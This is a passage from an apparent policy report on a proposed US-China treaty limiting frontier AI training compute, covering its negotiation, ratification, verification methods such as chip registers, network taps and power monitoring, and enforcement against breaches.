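Nobody has settled where a threshold should be. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Their own proposed treaty would let the safety institutes set the number. This is sensible given the uncertainty, but it means governments would sign without knowing which of their companies' models the treaty would cover.

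### Who has to join first

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country might need a couple of years. The draft therefore starts with those two governments as the only members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can admit others. A technical body under the council runs the system day to day and proposes changes to the limits, but either government can veto its decisions.

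An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a global agency instead. Its council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and it took most decisions by majority. The council could therefore have tightened a threshold over American or Chinese objections. The later draft removes this power, which makes it easier for the two governments to sign. But the later draft also lets them amend the treaty for every other member, which those members may resent.

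Taiwan's chip factories make its cooperation essential, but few governments recognise it as a state. MIRI suggests copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts inspections through an agreement with the IAEA and the United States without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft sets no condition for its entry into force, although members must move their chips into declared sites within 120 days of that date. A badly chosen condition can keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can block it, and it is still not in force.

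The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had a better rule, which required 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. An AI treaty could require ratification by the United States, China and enough other states to cover, say, 90 percent of the world's AI chips. No small state could then hold up the treaty, and the first members would know that few chips remained outside it.

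### What holdouts face and what members gain

Under MIRI's draft, only members could own or make AI chips in large numbers, and only under supervision. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but the technical body would normally refuse sales to outsiders. An outsider that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack.

Access to chips is a substantial reward for most countries, because they cannot make their own. The Montreal Protocol also combined rewards with penalties. Its members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

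Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. They describe a proposal for an international body that would certify that states comply with safety standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so each new member would make staying out more costly.

### When the limits end

MIRI's proposed agreement has no end date. MIRI suggests lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse exist. A state can leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A great power that had decided to leave would be unlikely to do this, and MIRI notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

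Drafters usually neglect to define when a treaty has achieved its goal. Finke surveyed the termination clauses of earlier agreements on weapons, climate and ozone and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. These clauses mostly deal with a member that wants to leave before the goal has been met.

Finke proposes limits that last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them, which must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the limits by two years or end them. This reverses the order governments followed on ozone, where the Vienna Convention of 1985 began with research and left binding limits for later.

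Governments can accept five-year limits more easily than permanent ones, but an end date creates two problems. Finke points out that developers can spend the five years preparing to race when the limits expire. A government that wants to race again also only has to reject both the conditions and the extension. If the limits continued until all members agreed to lift them, that government would lose its easy exit, but it might refuse to sign.

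Some conditions for ending the limits can also be manipulated. If the limits ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. Finke considers progress in safety research and preparedness the most accurate condition, but nobody has defined how much progress is enough.

### A path in six stages

MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once, and describes a hypothetical path towards it:

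1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, make confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, while other countries make safety commitments.
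4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the pause to solve the safety problems.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the planned incident channel cover parts of the first two stages. Building on these looks more feasible than a halt. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. But nothing limits training until stage four, and Scher and colleagues themselves warn that every delay makes monitoring harder.

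### The AI treaty that already exists

States can already sign one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members.

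A party must ensure that public authorities respect human rights and democratic processes when they use AI. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and challenge the result. Each party must also assess and reduce the risks from AI systems, consider whether to ban particular uses, and report on what it has done. For private companies, a party can apply the same rules or choose other measures that serve the convention's purpose.

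The convention's exemptions cover most of the activities that matter in an AI race. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights. An army could therefore develop a dangerous model, or a company could spend years training one, largely outside the treaty.

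The treaty is a framework convention, so it sets out general duties that states can make more specific in later protocols. They could in principle add a protocol on frontier AI, but China would first have to join the treaty itself, which is a European treaty on human rights. A new agreement between the United States and China would probably be easier to arrange.

### The case against a halt

China has little reason to sign a deal that keeps it permanently behind the United States. MIRI's ceiling would leave existing models in use, and American companies have the better ones and far more chips to run them on. This would favor the United States, even though the ceiling formally treats both countries alike and MIRI lists the loss of the American lead as a drawback of its plan. Even a pacing deal could preserve that lead indefinitely.

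*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), accepts this objection and responds that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China, and should offer to drop the threat in return for a pacing deal that binds both countries. Like the fines discussed earlier, throttling would work only if China expected to lose more from it than it would gain by racing.

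But such a threat does nothing to reduce the American temptation to race, so China would want a guarantee of its own. It would also have to believe that complying would end the pressure. Chip controls are the most obvious source of that pressure, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes American policy as caught between bargaining with them and enforcing them strictly. Washington cannot trade away a control it intends to keep whatever Beijing does. Making second place more attractive, for example by sharing access to models, might persuade China with less risk of confrontation.

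A halt would also delay any benefits that better models could bring to medicine, science and incomes. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, but say that people could keep using today's models and that the technical body could allow larger training runs for safe purposes such as medical technology.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on its length and on how much risk it removes. Suppose better AI would bring one unit of benefit a year for a century. A ten-year halt then forgoes ten of the 100 units, which equals the expected loss from a 10 percent chance of losing everything. The halt breaks even if it cuts that risk by 10 percentage points, and a 30-year halt would have to cut it by 30. This calculation leaves out the deaths in a disaster, which would strengthen the case for a halt, and the patients who would die waiting for a cure, which would strengthen the case for speed.

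Critics also fear that governments would abuse the powers they need to enforce a halt. Under the draft, governments would track researchers, monitor data centres and sometimes attack other countries' facilities. MIRI replies that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous to liberty, because it could leave a handful of people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. The draft also requires an attacker to explain its purpose publicly and forbids it from annexing territory or seeking regime change.

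The weak point is that the draft has the Executive Council review such attacks. Since the council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. An independent panel that could at least publish its findings would be a better check.

The most damaging objection to the draft as written is that algorithmic progress erodes a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in 4.2 years. Developers could then build it on 16 H100s in about a week, without asking permission. If the research ban cut the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the same drop would take 11.4 years.

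Sudden advances are harder to plan for. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself. The technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI considers impractical and wrong.

The draft also assumes that existing models cannot do much AI research, which Scher and colleagues judged to be true in August 2025. The developers' employees now worry about automated AI research. If existing models can find better training methods, a treaty has to control how people use them as well as how people train new ones, and Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive measures.

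### How long treaties take

The table gives the time from the start of formal talks to entry into force. New START is the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1 year 9 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
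| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 years 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | Almost 33 years so far |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgment, because governments often discuss a subject for years before they negotiate a text. The two fastest treaties built on earlier ones, whereas an AI treaty would have no such predecessor. New START replaced a treaty whose definitions and inspections both sides already knew, and the Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention, which had taken three years to negotiate.

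Even New START's 21-month timetable is long for AI. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a compute ceiling that negotiators chose at the start would, by the end, allow capabilities that originally required almost seven times as much compute.

In spring 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, one researcher forecast that the United States and China would need about four years to sign an agreement regulating dangerous training runs, with a 90 percent interval of two to eight years. The researcher counted from the point when officials and the public in both countries are alarmed enough to accept drastic measures, and assumed that the two governments then negotiate in good faith and that no catastrophe comes first. Even with that alarm and a determined campaign for an agreement, the researcher put the chance of such negotiations at only 40 percent.

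The estimate started from a weighted average of 4.5 years for five groups of past agreements. One group, the safeguards agreements that individual states make with the IAEA, took 9.4 years. Without it, the average falls to 3.3 years. The researcher then shortened the forecast because frightened leaders would probably hurry.

The conditions for starting to count the time to signature have probably not been met, since neither government is discussing limits on training. If the count had started with the Washington summit in September 2026, the central estimate for signature would be autumn 2030, with an interval from 2028 to 2034. By then, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP chosen today would allow models that now take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the negotiators would have to keep lowering it during the talks.

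### Deadlock over autonomous weapons

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under a convention that restricts particularly harmful conventional weapons. More than 12 years later, they still have no treaty, though they agreed on 11 non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out the elements of an agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding.

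One reason is that the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block progress. Russia has done this repeatedly, and the United States, India and Israel have also resisted a binding treaty. In a UN General Assembly vote in December 2024, 166 states supported further work on the subject and three opposed it, but General Assembly votes cannot oblige states to give up weapons.

Definitions have caused as much trouble. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined them so narrowly that a ban might cover nothing an army wants. Under its definition, for instance, nobody can stop such a weapon once it has started. Negotiators on frontier AI could run into the same problem with "superintelligence". MIRI's draft avoids it by presuming that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence.

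If talks deadlock in one forum, a treaty's supporters can negotiate elsewhere. After talks on landmines stalled under the same convention in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the ban still did much good because most of the countries where mines were killing people could join. A treaty on frontier AI that left out the two leading powers would restrain almost none of the important developers.

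### From signature to ratification

A signature does not usually bind a state to a treaty's main obligations. The state also has to ratify the treaty, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, used Uppsala University's database of 128 arms-control agreements to look for causes of the gap between signature and ratification. It tested whether states were less likely to ratify treaties with more verification measures, with procedures for handling disputes and violations, or with many members. None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap.

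Treaties with more verification even had a slightly smaller gap, though the correlation was weak. This is mildly encouraging for anyone drafting an AI treaty with strict inspections. But the database covers only agreements that governments reached, so it omits negotiations that failed because one side refused inspectors. The researchers add that companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules.

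They attribute the gap mainly to domestic politics, based on earlier research and individual cases rather than their own data. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and President Trump withdrew the US signature from the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. In China, the delays seem to come from strategic calculation and bargaining between ministries. The longer a signed treaty waits for ratification, the more likely it is that a new government with different aims will take office first.

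An AI treaty would therefore need supporters in both American parties before the president signed it. Writing the necessary domestic laws during the negotiations would also help, because otherwise a government could ratify a ceiling and still lack the power to stop a company from exceeding it.

### Faster legal routes

A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement. Nixon did this in May 1972, when he and Brezhnev signed a five-year freeze on missile launchers. Both houses of Congress approved it by ordinary majorities, and it took effect in October. A president can also make an agreement without Congress, but American law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment that limits the armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether a cap on training runs would count as such a limit.

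A president can easily undo an agreement that a predecessor made alone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made it a political agreement to avoid ratification. President Trump abandoned it less than three years later. A rival that expects such a reversal will be reluctant to give up anything it can't quickly recover, so an executive agreement suits a short pause or an exchange of information better than a halt lasting decades.

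States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it promised to apply the treaty at once instead of waiting the usual 30 days, and inspectors arrived before the treaty formally bound it. The main rules of world trade applied provisionally from 1948 until 1995. An AI treaty could provisionally freeze the largest training runs on the day of signature, while legislatures debated the rest of the treaty. But a state can normally end provisional application by announcing that it won't join, so the freeze would be weakest when a legislature seemed likely to reject the treaty.

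Diplomats can also prepare a text before their leaders want one. From 1984, negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention kept revising a "rolling text", so they had much of a treaty ready when the Cold War ended. MIRI's draft could be a starting point for a similar text on AI. American and Chinese experts could begin now by agreeing on how to count training compute and what qualifies as an AI chip, which would commit neither government to a limit. According to the 2023 forecast, such preparation would save only a little time, because leaders' willingness to make a deal matters more.

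Once a treaty is in force, its technical limits have to change faster than governments can ratify amendments. A two-thirds vote of the Montreal Protocol's members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member, including those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify. The members did both in June 1990. The faster phase-out took effect about eight months later, and the amendment took effect after about 25 months.

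MIRI's draft is faster still, because it lets the head of the technical body lower a compute threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. But the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China could restore the looser limit by withholding its consent. Given how quickly training methods improve, the limit should tighten by default. The treaty could cut the ceiling to a third each year unless both governments agreed to hold it steady, and a government that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade its rival.

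## Checking compliance with a treaty and answering a breach

A cap on training compute restrains rivals only if each government can tell whether the other is keeping to it. To check MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model, inspectors would need a list of every large group of AI chips, proof that the list is accurate, evidence of what the listed chips are doing, and a way to find unlisted chips.

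Three long reports examine ways to verify compliance with an AI treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that access can often replace technology, since inspectors who can enter a data centre need fewer sophisticated devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on network cables, sensors that measure power use and other signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could expose a violation by itself, so a cheater would have to get past all six. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a report from Oxford, assesses which agreements governments could verify under pessimistic assumptions about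 both technology and politics.

### Declaring the chips

Each government would file a register of its AI chips with their type, serial number and location. Other members could check the register against the supply chain, which has unusually few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the packaging that AI chips need, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, as *How to Catch a GPU* notes. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip as it left and follow it to a declared site. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, and a small site is easy to miss.

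The accounts would have to be very accurate. Suppose factories have shipped a million H100s, owners have scrapped 30,000, and declared sites hold 960,000. The missing 10,000 chips are only 1 percent of the total, but at the rate MIRI's figures imply, they would reach the ceiling in just over a day.

Chips sold before the treaty are the hardest to account for. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings for only 15 percent, though it looked only for large sites. Governments could demand sales records that Epoch's researchers cannot see, but the first register of chips would still have gaps.

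### Confirming the declaration

Inspectors can check a register by visiting data centres, counting the chips and leaving cameras to show whether any are removed. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately. Under New START, each side's inspectors did similar work at missile bases up to 18 times a year.

A chip can also help prove its location. As MIRI's *Summary* explains, servers in known places send the chip messages and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, but today's chips aren't designed to protect that key from a well-resourced government. Until chips can protect their keys, remote checks can help inspectors decide where to go first but can't replace visits.

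### Showing what the declared chips are doing

The same chips can train a model or run one for customers, and a cap on training compute restricts only training. One solution is to make large training runs impractical. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but send out little more than text when a model is answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could serve a model, but the groups could not efficiently train one together. This would prevent violations rather than just reveal them, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

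Where the treaty allows some training, inspectors need a record they can check. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. The procedure has four steps:

1. The tap computes a hash of the data, a short code that would be different if anyone had altered the original.
2. The inspectors receive only the hash, while the operator keeps the data.
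3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching data into a sealed computer.
4. That computer repeats the work and reports only whether it agrees with what the operator declared.

The operator cannot rewrite the record afterwards because the hashes would no longer match. The inspectors never see the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire between a cluster and the outside world, so that the results of undeclared work could not leave by wire without being recorded.

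*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to check a company that trains or runs a model for them. Repeated calculations rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding, so the method allows small differences. It also divides training into blocks that a checker can repeat separately, so nobody has to repeat the whole run.

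Inspectors also need to know that a machine isn't holding undeclared data or models. They can have the machine fill its memory with specified numbers, then request a random selection of them back faster than it could recalculate them. If the right numbers come back in time, the memory had no room for anything else. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo, a British engineering firm that builds verification equipment, estimates from tests on H200 chips that this would take about 43 minutes for one tray of newer GB200 chips. Checking the tray's disks as well could take more than 24 hours. A weekly check would take up 0.4 percent of the machine's time without the disks and at least 14 percent with them.

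### What a sample can catch

Recomputing everything would take roughly as much computing power as the original work, so inspectors would check a sample. If a fraction *f* of the recorded work is hidden training, and inspectors recompute *n* independently chosen pieces, the chance that they catch at least one piece of it is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Hidden share of the work | 100 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
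|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/*f* samples.

The formula assumes that the record is complete, that the operator can't predict which pieces the inspectors will choose, and that each piece represents the same amount of computing. It also assumes that recomputation always detects hidden training. If it does so only half the time, the inspectors need twice as many samples. A gap in the record is worse, because no number of samples can reveal work that was never recorded.

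How often inspectors sample determines how long detection takes. If a fraction *f* of the work is hidden and inspectors check *r* samples a day, the average wait is about 1/(*rf*) days. If 1 percent of the work is hidden and inspectors recompute ten pieces a day, they will find some of it after ten days on average, and they have a 95 percent chance of doing so within 30 days. Inspectors who saved the same 300 samples for a monthly audit would be just as likely to catch the violation, but only at the end of the month. The wait, plus the time to recompute a piece, is the detection step in the response-time test.

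A cheater gains little by training slowly. A site with 10,000 H100s that devoted 1 percent of its work to a forbidden run would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. At 0.1 percent, it would need more than three years. Either way, the record would contain the same amount of forbidden work, so a treaty could tie the number of samples to the amount of computing. Three samples for every 10²⁴ FLOP of recorded work would give a 95 percent chance of catching a run before it passes the ceiling, and six would give the same chance by the halfway point. At the lower rate, this site would need fewer than three samples a day, and a site with 100,000 chips would need about 26.

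### Reading the power supply

Power use provides evidence that does not depend on the operator's records. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, repeating the cycle about once a second, and a meter on the building's supply can detect the resulting pattern in power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested a detector on simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

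The researchers also tried to disguise the training. With the false-alarm rate set at 0.1 percent per run, their most effective disguise went undetected for a whole day in up to 13 percent of runs, so the detector's perfect score within six hours, mentioned earlier, does not hold in every setting. But in small-scale tests, this disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. If the same were true of large runs, a 120-day run would take between 232 and 440 days, which would give inspectors much more time.

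Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor on the power supply of one H200 chip to record the current during its normal, declared work. Software then flagged any readings that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, after a median of three seconds.

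The check depends on the recording of normal work. When the recording was faulty, the check sometimes raised constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, and sometimes missed all the hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can run known training to see whether the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every fault.

Scale is a further problem. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has, and the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One event is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip at a 10,000-chip site raised false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. They would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them.

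### Looking for undeclared chips

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, mostly by spotting their cooling equipment. They may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A site that satellites might miss could therefore exceed MIRI's ceiling in about a day. The paper compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they concentrate on monitoring known sites, although the search for hidden sites will fail first as training methods improve and violations need fewer chips.

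Tracking new chips at the factory makes the search for hidden chips easier over time. If no new chips can disappear, inspectors have to find only those hidden before the treaty began, and these will age and fail. The danger from hidden chips is greatest in the first few years, when the inspectorate is also least experienced.

For small sites, people may be better sources than satellites. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes that protect employees from retaliation and let them report a narrow set of violations privately, without publishing their employer's secrets. The sampling formula gives a rough idea of the programmes' value. If each person who knows about a hidden project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 39 percent with 50 people and 87 percent with 200. These figures are probably too high, because a government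 would choose the staff for their loyalty and could threaten their families.

Inspectors could also interview researchers. *Article IX* of an earlier draft treaty by MIRI provides for this to enforce the treaty's ban on certain research. For the same purpose, it provides for tracking where former AI researchers work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The number of people to monitor might be small. The commentary cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, who estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Still, monitoring scientists is a serious intrusion on people who may have done nothing wrong.

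Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without permission. But their evidence is hard for other governments to check, and agencies may not want to reveal how they got it. Intelligence is therefore more useful for choosing where to send inspectors than for proving a violation.

### Readiness, intrusion and cost

The three reports differ most on what governments could use now.

| Report | Usable now | Still to build | Demands on the inspected state |
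|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections, whistleblower programmes and interviews | Most other methods, which need years of research | Inspectors and cameras inside data centres |
| Baker and colleagues | Some assurance from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Reliable on-chip features, taps and sensors | Devices on large clusters that keep models and data confidential |
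| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources, but not rules on data-centre computing | Special-purpose devices and a data centre that both sides trust | Checks that could cover even secret military computing without exposing it |

Harack and colleagues expect rules on data-centre computing to become verifiable after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think governments with the political will could verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because Scher and Thiergart would use human inspectors, while Harack and colleagues would wait for verification machines that protect secrets.

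Governments have good reasons to prefer machines to human inspectors. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how to copy or attack it. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton recounts that around 1990 Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. The United States and China could each hold similar inspections at a data centre now, without waiting for a treaty.

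The reports also differ on scale. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips for several months. At the rate MIRI's figures imply, 5,000 H100s could do about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, about 40 times MIRI's ceiling. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may have to monitor fairly small sites, because several could work together. A treaty with a higher ceiling would be easier to verify but would permit more dangerous models, so negotiators should ask what inspectors can check before choosing the ceiling.

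None of the three gives an agreed price. Cankaya suggests that governments and companies would accept verification equipment that costs less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, of the price of the hardware it monitors. At 2025 prices, a site with 100,000 H100s would hold about $3.1 billion worth of chips, so 1 percent would be $31 million. Worldwide spending on developing this equipment has been less than that. According to tomsmilton, who runs Amodo and would benefit from more funding, it totaled under £15 million by August 2026, with about 15 engineers working on it full-time. If those figures are right, the five years of serious effort have hardly begun.

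### The pilots of 2026

Published results so far concern single components. The results for Kimpson's power monitor and Amodo's memory wipes come from real chips, though Amodo scaled its figures up to a larger machine. Amodo is also building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of H200s, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

A start-up called Lucid is preparing a tougher test. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a system for two servers with a total of 16 H100s, which will check where the chips are, how people use them and which model is loaded on them. A government-funded research institute will host the system and try to defeat it, using a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 percent. Lucid has promised to publish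 the failures too, but has not yet reported results.

Publishing the failures matters because engineers have built the parts faster than anyone has tried to break them. Lucid cites a review by Amodo that found good progress on algorithms but rated physical security, reliable installation of taps and the security of recomputation servers as "not on track". Attempts to break recomputation had not started. Lucid says its own project is not ready for a treaty and nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

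Some chips can already certify which software they are running, but the parties have to trust the chipmaker, and Beijing is unlikely to trust an American one. Cryptographers can also prove that a model produced a given answer without revealing the model. These proofs have historically taken vastly more computing than producing the answer, though researchers have been reducing the difference, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 specialists. Much of the meeting concerned proving which version of a model is running. This may be ready first because companies have commercial reasons to want it, but it would help inspectors check compliance with a rule about releases more than with a cap on training.

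### From an alarm to a finding

Cankaya notes that a mismatch could come from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the inspectors' software. Cheaters have less to fear if they can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends with a verdict of either error or intent.

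The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out steps for a member that doubts another's compliance. The first state can ask for clarification, and the other has ten days to reply. The first state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, which the suspected state has no right to refuse. Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, and the state can then keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours, so the whole delay can be five days. By 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection, partly because accusing another government is a diplomatic risk and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

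Five days is long enough for people at a data centre to move chips or delete files. Hashes would help at declared sites, because inspectors would hold a fingerprint of each day's work before they voiced any suspicion. They would have no such record for undeclared sites, so an AI treaty should allow access within hours.

A state suspected of a breach may still refuse to admit inspectors. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea, and the next month North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, so that other members could respond without first proving what was inside the site.

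### Suspension, sanctions and force

The mildest material penalty is to suspend the benefits of membership. In a treaty that controls the supply of chips, members could stop deliveries to the suspected state within days and resume them if it cleared its name. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes starting with closer scrutiny, then referring serious or repeated violations to an international body. Members could then jointly impose export controls and exclude the violator from shared computing power. Suspending deliveries would have less effect on China as it learned to make its own chips, and none on a state that had already stockpiled enough.

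A state can also suspend its own obligations. Finke notes that Russia did this with New START in 2023, accusing the United States of non-compliance. A state that wants to escape a treaty can make the same accusation as one that has been wronged, so an independent finding on whether a breach occurred is valuable even when it cannot compel anyone.

Sanctions usually have to be imposed by a political body. The IAEA can inspect only with a state's consent and cannot enforce compliance itself, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects an "IAEA for AI" to have the same limits. The IAEA's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China are both permanent members and can veto any resolution. A treaty that relied on the council could therefore punish almost every other country, but not the two it was mainly meant to restrain. The realistic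 penalties against either of them are those the other can impose alone, such as withholding technology, restricting trade or resuming its own development.

Destroying a data centre by force doesn't reliably destroy a model that someone has already copied. Between nuclear powers, an attack also risks a catastrophe at least as bad as the one the treaty is meant to prevent. An attack is more plausible against a smaller state outside the treaty, especially while the data centre is being built, when there may be no model to copy.

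### Iran, 2002 to 2025

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme shows how long governments can take to act after they learn of a problem.

| Date | What happened | Time since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | An opposition group exposed a secret enrichment site at Natanz | – |
| September 2005 | The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance | 3 years 1 month |
| December 2006 | The Security Council imposed its first sanctions | 4 years 4 months |
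| January 2014 | Iran began limiting enrichment under an interim deal | 11 years 5 months |

Earlier negotiations with Britain, France and Germany had led Iran to suspend enrichment from late 2003, but it resumed in early 2006. That spring it was running a single group of 164 centrifuges, and by the time of the interim deal it had installed about 19,000.

Most of the delay came after inspectors had reported their findings. They visited Natanz in February 2003 and reported that year on nuclear work that Iran had hidden for almost two decades. Governments then spent two years deciding whether to call this non-compliance, partly because the Europeans wanted to try negotiating first. They took another 15 months to agree on sanctions that Russia and China would accept. The sanctions took years to hurt, and the harshest measures, against Iran's oil exports and banks, came only in 2012.

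Military force was faster, but it made verification harder. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

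An AI treaty enforced as slowly as the first sanctions on Iran would fail. Those sanctions took more than four years, whereas in Gan's model the follower needs only 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause.

### Penalties that start automatically

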